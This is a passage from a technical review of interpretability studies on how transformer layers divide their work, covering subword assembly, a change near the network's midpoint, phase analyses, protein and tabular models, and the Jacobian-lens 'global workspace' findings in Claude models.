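Here $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ from normalisation. The first term shows which tokens attract each other regardless of position. For "iens", head 7 gives "sap" the highest value of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and "Al" the second highest, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The two terms that contain only positions favour nearby tokens. Combined with the first term, they direct attention to a nearby token that is likely to form a word with the current one.

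Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by how well its first term ranks frequent two-token sequences above others. Their metric, AUROC, is the chance that a random frequent sequence scores higher than a random other sequence, so guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 reached 0.88. This result is hard to reconcile with Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token alone, although it fits Llama 2, where no patch before Layer 1 had any effect.

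Weights show which tokens a head tends to attend to, but not whether later layers use what it copies. In two larger GPT-2 models, Busigin and Pinter found that patching the whole residual stream at the last piece after Layer 1 closed only 2.3 percent of the gap, so the first layer may only begin to link a word's pieces. Kamoda and colleagues also could not explain what stops the mechanism from merging a complete word with the token before it.

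### Depth in different models

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, attention carried information to the last piece and MLPs in the same or nearby layers combined it. The table shows, for eight of the models, the first layer (counted from zero) after which patching the residual stream at the last piece closes at least 80 percent of the gap.

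| Model | Layers in model | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | RoPE | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | RoPE | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

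A model uses position encoding to track token order. Learned encoding adds a trained vector for each absolute position. RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their score depends on the distance between tokens, and ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to distance. For words split into two tokens, all six RoPE models reached the threshold by Layer 3, while the five models with learned encoding reached it between Layers 5 and 10. Model size, training data and tokenizer did not separate the two groups.

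Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token directly, whereas a model with learned encoding must first work out the distance from two absolute positions. They have not tested this explanation. They also claim that position encoding governs depth, but the comparison cannot establish this because no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding. The association is still strong. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B are of similar size and trained on the same text, but patching the stream after Layer 1 closes 60 percent of the gap in Pythia and 4 percent in GPT-Neo.

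They also report that models assemble words in the first 6–30 percent of their layers. That range roughly fits two-token words, but BLOOM needs more than half its layers for four-token words. Relative depth can also be misleading for short words. Pythia 1B and 6.9B both take until Layer 3, although 6.9B has twice as many layers.

Model size seems to affect how well early layers assemble words, though it may not determine the depth at which they do so. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split questions into single characters in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. Accuracy on easy science questions fell by 24.5 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 2.3 in the 7B version, where more whole words were readable in the early layers. This pattern is less consistent across model families. At the best layer, they could read 54 percent of the words in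 Qwen2.5 7B and 70 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, yet Llama's accuracy fell by 35.8 points.

The apparent depth also depends on how it is measured. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter's patching reaches its threshold by layer 2 for two-piece words, and Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test works best at layers 5–7. Kaplan and colleagues also applied a lens based on the input embeddings to artificially split words, and it peaks around layer 15. These methods were tested on different sets of words, but they also have different requirements. Patching requires only that later layers can complete the word, while the lens requires a vector that already resembles that of the finished word.

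### Predicting failure from an early layer

If the early layers determine whether a word's tokens are assembled into a word, their activations should predict whether assembly succeeds. Busigin and Pinter treated the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity as successes and the fifth with the lowest as failures, then subtracted the failures' average activation from the successes'. They used activations from the layer where patching reaches its 80 percent threshold. In Llama 2, the resulting direction separated the two groups of isolated words with an AUROC of 0.94. A second direction, fitted to split words inside Wikipedia sentences, reached 0.97. The first direction, fitted only to isolated words, scored 0.91 on words in sentences.

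These scores are higher than a detector would achieve in practice, because the test left out the middle 60 percent of splits, where success is hardest to judge. The splits were artificial even in the sentences. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits, because they have no unsplit form to compare against.

### Word assembly and the four tests

Of the stages, word assembly has the strongest evidence of a distinct function. The patches affect split words far more than ordinary phrases, and deleting the whole-word updates impairs the model's use of a country's name. Yang and colleagues tested the timing by removing the direction of the correct word from the positions of its characters, from a chosen layer to the top. Accuracy fell sharply when they started early but hardly changed when they started late. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the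 words were readable in the early layers, but removing them there greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the others became readable later, when removal had little effect.

The evidence that word assembly has sharp boundaries is mixed. In Llama 2, assembly starts abruptly at Layer 1, but where it ends depends on how many tokens make up the word. In the OPT and GPT-2 models, it builds up gradually over many layers. A single text can contain both whole words that need no assembly and words that are still incomplete after several layers.

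The evidence on order is indirect. The MLP can combine the pieces only after attention has delivered them, and the relays in longer words run in sequence. However, none of these experiments moved layers across the boundary and measured the effect on word assembly. Moving the first layer does severe damage, but it disrupts everything else along with word assembly.

In English, the two-step mechanism appears in all twelve models, but at different depths. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that model families combine pieces differently. In Aya and Gemma 2, adding the separate vectors of two pieces gives something close to the whole word, while Llama models need to process the pieces together first. The depth may also vary by language. Mehta and colleagues report that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language,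 as for the same content in English. If extra pieces require extra layers in Odia too, its words will be assembled in later layers. A layer that holds complete words in Llama 2 may therefore still hold fragments in OPT 6.7B, or in Llama 2 itself when the text is in another language.

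## The change near the middle of the network

In most models, the early layers finish assembling short words. The remaining layers may also divide into stages, and the best candidate for another boundary is near the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues had already seen moved layers start to behave differently. Csordás and colleagues examined this region in the most detail. They measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream and what changes when a layer is removed. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and they repeated the measurements on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3.

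### The size and direction of each update

Two numbers describe a layer's update. The first is its length relative to the stream it joins, and the second is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad c_l = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\|a_l + m_l\|\,\|h_l\|}.$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative length $r_l$ stays fairly steady through the first half of the stack, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest in the attention sublayers.

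The design alone should make the relative contribution of layers decline somewhat with depth. Each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output does not grow when the stream does. Before training, all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length, and the stream gets longer as these outputs add up. If every layer added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream would have length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers, and the next layer's relative contribution would be $1/\sqrt{l}$. That is 0.32 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 79. Training could offset the decline by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. Growth of the stream should therefore cause a gradual decline that is steepest in the earliest layers, rather than a steady first half followed by a drop.

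The cosine between an update and the stream shows whether the update strengthens or weakens what the stream already contains. For example, if the stream is (3, 4, 0), where each number is the strength of one feature, the update (0, 2, 0) strengthens the second feature and has a cosine of 0.8. The update (−3, 0, 0) erases the first feature and has a cosine of −0.6, while (0, 0, 2) writes a new feature and has a cosine of 0.

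In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the midpoint it switches abruptly to positive, at about the layer where the updates become smaller. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model stops erasing information there and starts strengthening existing features.

The cosine can hide new features, as they acknowledge. In the example above, the update (−3, 0, 3) has a cosine of −0.42 and would count as erasure, although half of its squared length comes from a new feature. Models also seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the sign harder to interpret. The change of sign is therefore good evidence that the kind of update changes, but only weak evidence of what the updates do.

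### What depends on a skipped layer

To find out which layers rely on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time without layer $s$. For every later layer $l$, they compared its normal update with its update in the altered run (marked with a bar):

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}.$$

They recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only for particular calculations. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the updates of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second-half layers still affect the prediction at the current token about as much as the first-half layers do, but most of them have almost no effect on later tokens.

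This combination suggests that the second half of the network refines the current prediction. Suppose layer 50 computes the price of three sets of clothes while processing one token of a word problem. Later tokens that need the price could retrieve it through attention from layer 51 upwards, so skipping layer 50 at the earlier token should change the computation at the later ones. If skipping it changes the prediction at that token but nothing at later ones, the layer's output probably served only to choose the next word.

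The inference has two weaknesses. First, later layers have fewer layers above them to use their output. In an 80-layer model, a result from layer 10 can influence 70 higher layers at later tokens, while a result from layer 70 can influence only 10. The effect on later tokens should therefore shrink with depth in any transformer, although this wouldn't explain an abrupt drop at the halfway point. Second, the intervention leaves the text unchanged. If the model has already written the price down, later tokens can read it there, and skipping the layer that first produced it will seem harmless.

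A third problem is that the measurements are not independent of one another. Every layer normalises its input, so it responds to the direction of the stream and not to its length. Skipping an update of relative length $r$ and cosine $c$ changes the stream's direction by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{r\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+rc}.$$

With $c = 0$, an update of relative length 0.4 turns the stream by 22 degrees, and one of 0.1 turns it by 6 degrees. Layers with small updates therefore tend to disturb later layers less, whatever those updates contain. The drop in update size partly explains the weak effects in the second half, but it does not explain why these small updates still change the current prediction so much.

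"Refinement" also has a narrower meaning here than in the original hypothesis. If each layer corrected the error left by the previous one, skipping a layer would leave more for the next to correct and so change its update. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer hardly changes the updates that follow. The updates look more like separate pieces of evidence added to one total. This would explain why an MLP in the second half kept producing its usual output when Lad and colleagues moved it to a different position. It is also consistent with prediction neurons becoming common in the same half.

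Csordás and colleagues checked their interpretation with the logit lens. The KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final prediction starts to fall, and the overlap between their top five tokens starts to rise, at about the same depth as the other changes. But as with any logit-lens curve, the model may have formed its prediction earlier, in directions the lens cannot decode.

### The prompts and the exceptions

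Unless they state otherwise, Csordás and colleagues based these results on ten random GSM8K problems. Because they report the maximum effect, a large value in the first half may come from a single unusual token. A small value in the second half means that no token in the ten problems produced a large effect, which is stronger evidence about arithmetic but little evidence about other kinds of text.

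The pattern appears in the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. Training the 70B model to follow instructions made all layers somewhat more important for later tokens, but a large difference between the two halves of the network remained. The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, where the contributions of later layers stay more stable, especially in the 14B model.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers contribute less than its late ones and don't seem to build on what lower layers computed at previous tokens. Large-scale movement of information between tokens starts only around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer collects features from many earlier layers and passes most of them on to later tokens. Its late layers still have reduced effects on later tokens. If the boundary is where the model stops gathering context and starts refining, it must lie well above the midpoint in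 this model.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct connections between pairs of layers. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and did not let the change spread further. Most pairs showed little connection, but a few were strongly connected, and these layers were not always close together. So even if the stack has a boundary, a mechanism can consist of a few scattered layers on one side of it.

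### Harder problems

Within one forward pass, each step can use only the results of lower layers, so harder problems should require more layers. In their first test of this, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's residual stream after a given layer with an average over many other tokens. If doing this after layer 40 no longer affects the answer, the layers above 40 do not use information from that token to produce it.

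In an arithmetic example, all tokens remained important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and later steps of the calculation did not use deeper layers than the first step did. The 70B model gave the same result. The result was less clear for a question that required linking two facts, but the second half of the network again contributed little. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but still about the same number for every step.

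For a more systematic test, they summarised each problem with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. This is the same kind of weighted average as the expected layer in the BERT studies. They applied it to MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and to MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts to be linked, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models do not break a problem into parts and combine the results, but process everything with a fixed amount of computation.

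That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The score counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out any calculation that a model completes at the current token. The score also changes little when a model uses a few more layers. If the first 40 layers of a model had equal effects and the rest had none, the score would be 20.5, and a harder problem that used four more layers would raise it only to 22.5. When the answer includes written working, a model may also handle a harder problem by using more tokens without using more layers per token. Other experiments did find intermediate results appearing in order across the layers, such as "Mars" before "red" in a Claude model, and successive steps of arithmetic in the workspace studies.

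How much of its depth a model uses may depend on training as much as on architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small models of 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic. Some were ordinary transformers, and others used MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer trained to predict both the questions and the answers made little use of its second half, as in the large models. One trained to predict only the answers used many more of its layers. The suggested explanation is that questions are largely unpredictable, and modelling this uncertainty takes up the later layers. The MoEUT models used more depth in both cases.

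The evidence is only four examples examined by hand, but it suggests that models learn to use the second half of their layers for refinement when they are trained to predict ordinary text. This may be hard to undo. After 10,000 steps of further training on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use its later layers more, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### Shallow and deep models

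If deeper models used their extra layers for new kinds of computation, a shallow model's activations should be poor predictors of some of the deeper model's layers. This is what Csordás and colleagues set out to test with the linear maps that also support the use of relative depth. They fitted one from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. With 28 and 48 layers, this takes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps. They scored each map by its relative error,

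$$\frac{\|h_l^{14\mathrm{B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5\mathrm{B}})\|}{\|h_l^{14\mathrm{B}}\|},$$

where $f_{lm}$ predicts layer $l$ of the large model from layer $m$ of the small one. The error was lowest for layers at the same relative depth, all the way up the stack. Csordás and colleagues describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller, which reaches its prediction in finer steps.

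The experiment took 80 GPU-days and covers only one pair of models. Its measure is also biased towards similarity, because a new computation that changes a small part of a very long vector adds little to the relative error, even if the answer depends on it. The maps therefore show that processing is broadly similar in the two models, but they do not rule out new steps in the deeper one.

Depth does seem to improve performance. Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher even after controlling for layer width. Either smaller steps are useful in themselves, or the deeper models do something that the linear maps don't capture.

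### How sharp the boundary is

Csordás and colleagues identify the change from plots in which several measures shift at about the same depth. This is better evidence than a bend in one curve, but they do not test whether a step fits the data better than a smooth transition. Three other studies describe phases or regimes across depth, but they use very different methods to identify them.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report three phases with consistent boundaries in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens of a prompt and computed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, this similarity was 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third.

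The paper defines the phases by formula, with boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, and describes no procedure for detecting a change. For models with 12, 22 and 28 layers, rounding down puts the boundaries at layers 3 and 9, 5 and 16, and 7 and 21. The agreement between models follows from this definition, since any curve would yield three phases with the same proportions.

Pandey and colleagues include one useful control. In untrained models, the similarity between neighbouring states stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so the variation with depth must come from training. The rest of their evidence is thin. They used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, carried out no interventions, and label the data in one chart on ambiguous words as "mock data". Their middle phase also continues through the midpoint without a break. This does not contradict the Llama result, because similarity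 between neighbouring states detects this change poorly. In Llama 3.1 70B, it is high throughout, often close to 1, even though the direction of the updates reverses.

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did find an abrupt change, though not near the middle. The paper approximated each layer by the linear map that best turns its input into its output over 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The map's singular values measure how strongly it transmits different directions, and its effective rank is the number of singular values above a threshold set relative to the largest. A layer with a low effective rank compresses its input into few directions. The table gives each layer's effective rank in GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, with layers numbered from zero.

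| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 683 | 740 | 728 | 323 | 357 | 384 | 419 | 468 | 540 | 628 | 711 | 756 |

The rank falls by more than half between layers 2 and 3, then recovers a little at every later layer. This gives one sharp boundary at about a quarter of the depth, but no second boundary between a middle and a late phase. Fu and colleagues still describe three phases, partly because of similarities between layers measured with CKA. They also label individual layers "Syntax Analysis" or "Semantic Core", but they take these labels from earlier research and do not test them.

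Even the sharp drop depends on the model and the method. Llama 3.2 1B compresses more gradually, a small DeepSeek-R1 model only mildly, and RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, hardly at all. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that also captures non-linear changes, the effective rank stayed high throughout. It is also uncertain how well the linear map describes a layer. For a best-fitting map, the unexplained fraction of the output should be at most 1, but the published values for GPT-2 range from 9 to 38.

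The third study makes the most modest claim about boundaries. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switched off attention updates at every position except the last, from a chosen layer to the top of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. They then measured how the next-token predictions changed at two earlier words, "recognition" and "symbolic", in the phrase "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods".

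Interventions that began at later layers generally changed the predictions less, although the curves were uneven and differed between the two words. Part of this decline results from the method itself, because starting at layer 4 removes twenty attention updates and starting at layer 20 removes only four. The difference between the words is more informative. Gupta and colleagues found with tuned lenses that the depth at which a prediction settles varies from token to token, and the difference supports that finding with evidence from an intervention.

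In a separate comparison, they switched off either all attention updates or all MLP updates from a given layer onward. When they started low in the stack, removing the MLPs lowered the rank of the model's original top choice by several orders of magnitude. Removing attention had a much smaller effect. This agrees with the drop in attention contributions that Csordás and colleagues found, and with the view that the second half of the network mainly processes each token separately.

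Nishikawa and colleagues describe early, intermediate and late regimes, but call them "coarse-grained emergent descriptors" and assign them no layer numbers. They define a critical depth for each token, beyond which the intervention no longer matters, but do not calculate it because they have not chosen a threshold. Their caution is justified given that they used one small model and two example prompts, and it also fits the wider evidence. Llama 3.1 changes markedly near its midpoint, but no study has yet located a boundary by testing whether an abrupt step or a gradual slope fits the data better, and then checked the result on new text and other models.

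### A grammar with known levels

In ordinary language, nobody knows exactly what a model has to compute at each step. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* avoids this problem by using an artificial grammar with three levels of eight symbols each. Every symbol expands into two or three symbols of the level below, and the symbols at the bottom are the words. The model has to predict the last word of a sentence from the words before it.

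In the simpler version, every symbol expands into three, so all sentences have 27 words and the same tree. A model that uses only the last group of three words can narrow the answer to about two candidates on average, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. To do better, it has to infer how this group fits into a group of nine words, and then how the nine fit into the whole sentence. The lowest possible loss at each of the three levels is known in advance.

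In a three-layer transformer, a linear probe at the last position reached the best loss for the first level of the grammar after layer 1, for the second after layer 2 and for the third after layer 3. This is the clearest known case of successive levels becoming readable at successive layers. The task makes this order likely, because each level's symbols are built from those below and the model has only as many layers as the grammar has levels.

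The result changes when the trees vary. Three neighbouring words that look like a group may instead be the end of one group followed by a pair, and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes. This ambiguity raises the lowest loss that a model seeing only the last three words can reach to about $\ln 2 + 0.75\ln 2 \approx 1.21$. The ideal solution, the inside-outside algorithm, has two passes. The inside pass combines words into larger and larger groups. The outside pass then brings information from the whole sentence back down to the single word, ruling out groupings that do not fit.

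These two passes match the division that transformers with 6 and 12 layers learned, where the highest-level symbol is readable by about the middle and later layers refine the prediction. The 12-layer model learned no better than the 6-layer one, so six layers are apparently enough. But the 12-layer model still used all its layers, spreading the same work over twice as many, with the change at its own midpoint. The linear maps between the two Qwen models also suggest that the work spreads out in this way.

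The grammar study shows that the task can cause a change near the middle, without any special feature of the middle layers. It is less certain that Llama's change has the same cause. An outside pass has to run in order because each level needs the result from the level above, so skipping one layer should disturb the next. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, skipping a late layer barely affects the layers after it. The grammar study also relies on probes, and it reads the highest-level symbol at the ninth word but the prediction at the 26th. Skipping layers in the grammar models would show whether their second half behaves like Llama's.

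### Protein and tabular models

If the change came only from the statistics of human language, models trained on other data should not show it. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the layer-skipping test on 26 protein models from seven families in *From Words to Amino Acids*. These models predict amino acids in a protein as language models predict words. Many fill in masked positions instead of working from left to right, so their "future" tokens are other masked positions that the intervention does not alter.

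In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and the contrast between earlier and later layers grew with model size. In the widely used ESM2 family, it was clear in models with at least 150 million parameters. In the largest version (15 billion parameters), many of the layers in the second half could be skipped with little effect on later computation. Models that do not work from left to right also had a second region of weak effects among their early layers, so their layers do not simply divide into two halves.

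ESM3, which handles both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of proteins, has its main change at about 60 percent depth. Before that point, it represents a protein similarly whether it receives the sequence or the structure. The two representations diverge in the later layers, where most of the improvement in predicting the effects of mutations also occurs. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert both kinds of input to a common form, which delays the main computation. ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, follows the general pattern, but the contrast does not increase with model size. The division between influential and refining layers therefore extends well beyond language, but its position depends on what the model must process first.

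Models for tabular data depend most on their early layers and use later ones for refinement, with no clear change at the midpoint. In experiments by Rezaei Balef and colleagues, skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while the models largely recovered from losing a middle or late one. Two models that process the table extensively before the first transformer layer depended less on their early layers.

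Rezaei Balef and colleagues also trained a small model with six layers and another that applied a single layer up to six times. The second performed almost identically with about a fifth of the parameters, whereas one layer applied only once did clearly worse. At least for this task, the model needs repeated processing but not different weights at each depth.

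## Evidence for a shared workspace in the middle layers

Skipping layers can show that the middle layers matter, but not what they represent. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the layers between about 38 and 92 percent depth share a small set of representations, each tied to a word. Once some layers have written "spider" into this set, many other parts of the model can use it for whatever the text requires. The researchers call the set a global workspace, after global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access.

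Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues took readings at 25 evenly spaced depths and numbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38 percent of the way up the stack. Neighbouring readings are about 4 percent apart, which limits how precisely the readings can locate a boundary.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

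The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks which words would become more likely if the residual stream at some layer changed slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and let $\delta$ be a small change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and reaches the last layer $L$ at the same token and, through attention, at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the effect is linear:

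$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta \qquad (t' \ge t).$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix that holds the derivative of each entry in the final vector with respect to each entry in the earlier one. Multiplying the result by the unembedding $W_U$ gives the approximate change in each token's score.

On a single prompt, this matrix mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say certain words with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues isolate the general tendency by averaging over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

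$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context. In one context out of 100, where the text includes a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight", so the lens output for this direction is "spider".

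The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens also has one matrix per layer, but its training lets it skip ahead to the answer, as it did with "red" in the Mars example. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) that the J-lens should avoid this because a Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in a concept, too small to set off the later processing that leads to the answer.

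The J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens and the tuned lens through most of the network, but it is better at finding directions that the model uses. On questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, deleting the J-lens direction for that concept changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it could plausibly appear further on. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

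### The J-space and its capacity

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with no negative weights:

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i + r, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad c_i \ge 0.$$

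The sum is the activation's J-space component and $r$ is the remainder. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly.

$k$ is the number of J-lens vectors that can be added, one at a time, before another improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. It varies with the text, but is close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the workspace. With that many vectors, the J-space component never explains more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. Most of what the model represents therefore lies outside the J-space, including much of its information about syntax and formatting.

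In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate ideas, because several may describe facets of a single object or scene. Experiments with lists of 80 words support this. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were in the J-lens's top 25 somewhere in the workspace, but only one or two were at any single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared almost at once.

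### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers. They found three blocks of layers, which they call sensory (roughly the first third), workspace (the long middle) and motor (the last few layers). Four other measures change at about the same depths.

| Measure | Sensory layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
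| How often a top J-lens word is the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis, which is high when a few words stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top word recurs at nearby tokens, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

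Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the workspace layers gave "fruit", "thinking" and "orange". The last layers gave only "edly", the next piece of the word to copy.

These measures are not fully independent, because all of them derive from the J-lens. The upper boundary results partly from how the lens is defined. As $\ell$ approaches the last layer, $J_\ell$ approaches the identity matrix, so the lens has to converge on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues say they placed this boundary by inspection and have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one.

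The lower boundary may appear because the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read them. The lens could fail because, at layer 20, it uses a single average matrix to approximate the remaining 80 percent of the network. Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open. They also warn that sampling only 25 depths makes the blocks look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually or have smaller blocks within the large ones.

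The weights provide some evidence that the workspace is shared. Gurnee and colleagues fed single J-lens vectors into the next MLP sublayer. In the workspace layers, the output was up to about ten times as large as for random directions, but there was no such difference in earlier layers. The directions that individual neurons write to produced no comparable increase at any depth. The test used one vector at a time, whereas a real input contains many at once.

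A small group of attention heads also seems to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 percent of workspace heads that did this best. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the J-lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads from the same layers. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions.

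These copying heads are concentrated in the first half of the workspace. MLP neurons read from the J-space most in the workspace's early layers and write to it most in the later ones. Across its layers, the workspace therefore shifts from distributing information toward preparing output. This fits the drop in attention's contribution that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, although the evidence comes from different models.

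### Mixing two words

One experiment tests the lower boundary without relying on the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$. They used sixteen pairs of country names and forty sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 (only country B) to 1 (only country A). At every layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its pure-B state towards its pure-A state. This can be written as

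$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\|^2}.$$

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed the blend on unchanged, an input that is 30 percent country A would give a share of about 0.3.

The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about layer 38, the share instead stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The J-lens measures also place the start of the workspace at about this depth.

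More detailed measurements show a less abrupt change. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much $\alpha$ must rise for the share to go from 10 to 90 percent. This width fell steeply between layers 21 and 42, about a fifth of the stack. In the most ambiguous blends, the J-space component had clearly settled on one country by about the halfway point, while many of the remaining components were still near 0.5. Both had settled by the middle of the workspace. Layer 38 is therefore near the end of a rapid transition in the average response, and full commitment comes later.

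A late choice does not require a special layer, either. Suppose every layer applies the same mild correction, turning a share $s$ into $3s^2 - 2s^3$. A share of 0.40 then becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while a share of 0.60 rises to 0.97. Identical small steps can therefore produce an either-or outcome, as iterative refinement would predict. The experiment is good evidence that the model resolves ambiguity in this part of the stack, but weaker evidence that a new stage begins there. It also used only country names, and the model never receives blended embeddings in ordinary use.

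### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the J-lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged concepts. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and computed the stream's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. They then exchanged the two coordinates:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c).$$

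If the stream had a coordinate of 5 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", it now has 0.2 for "spider" and 5 for "ant". The part of the stream at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

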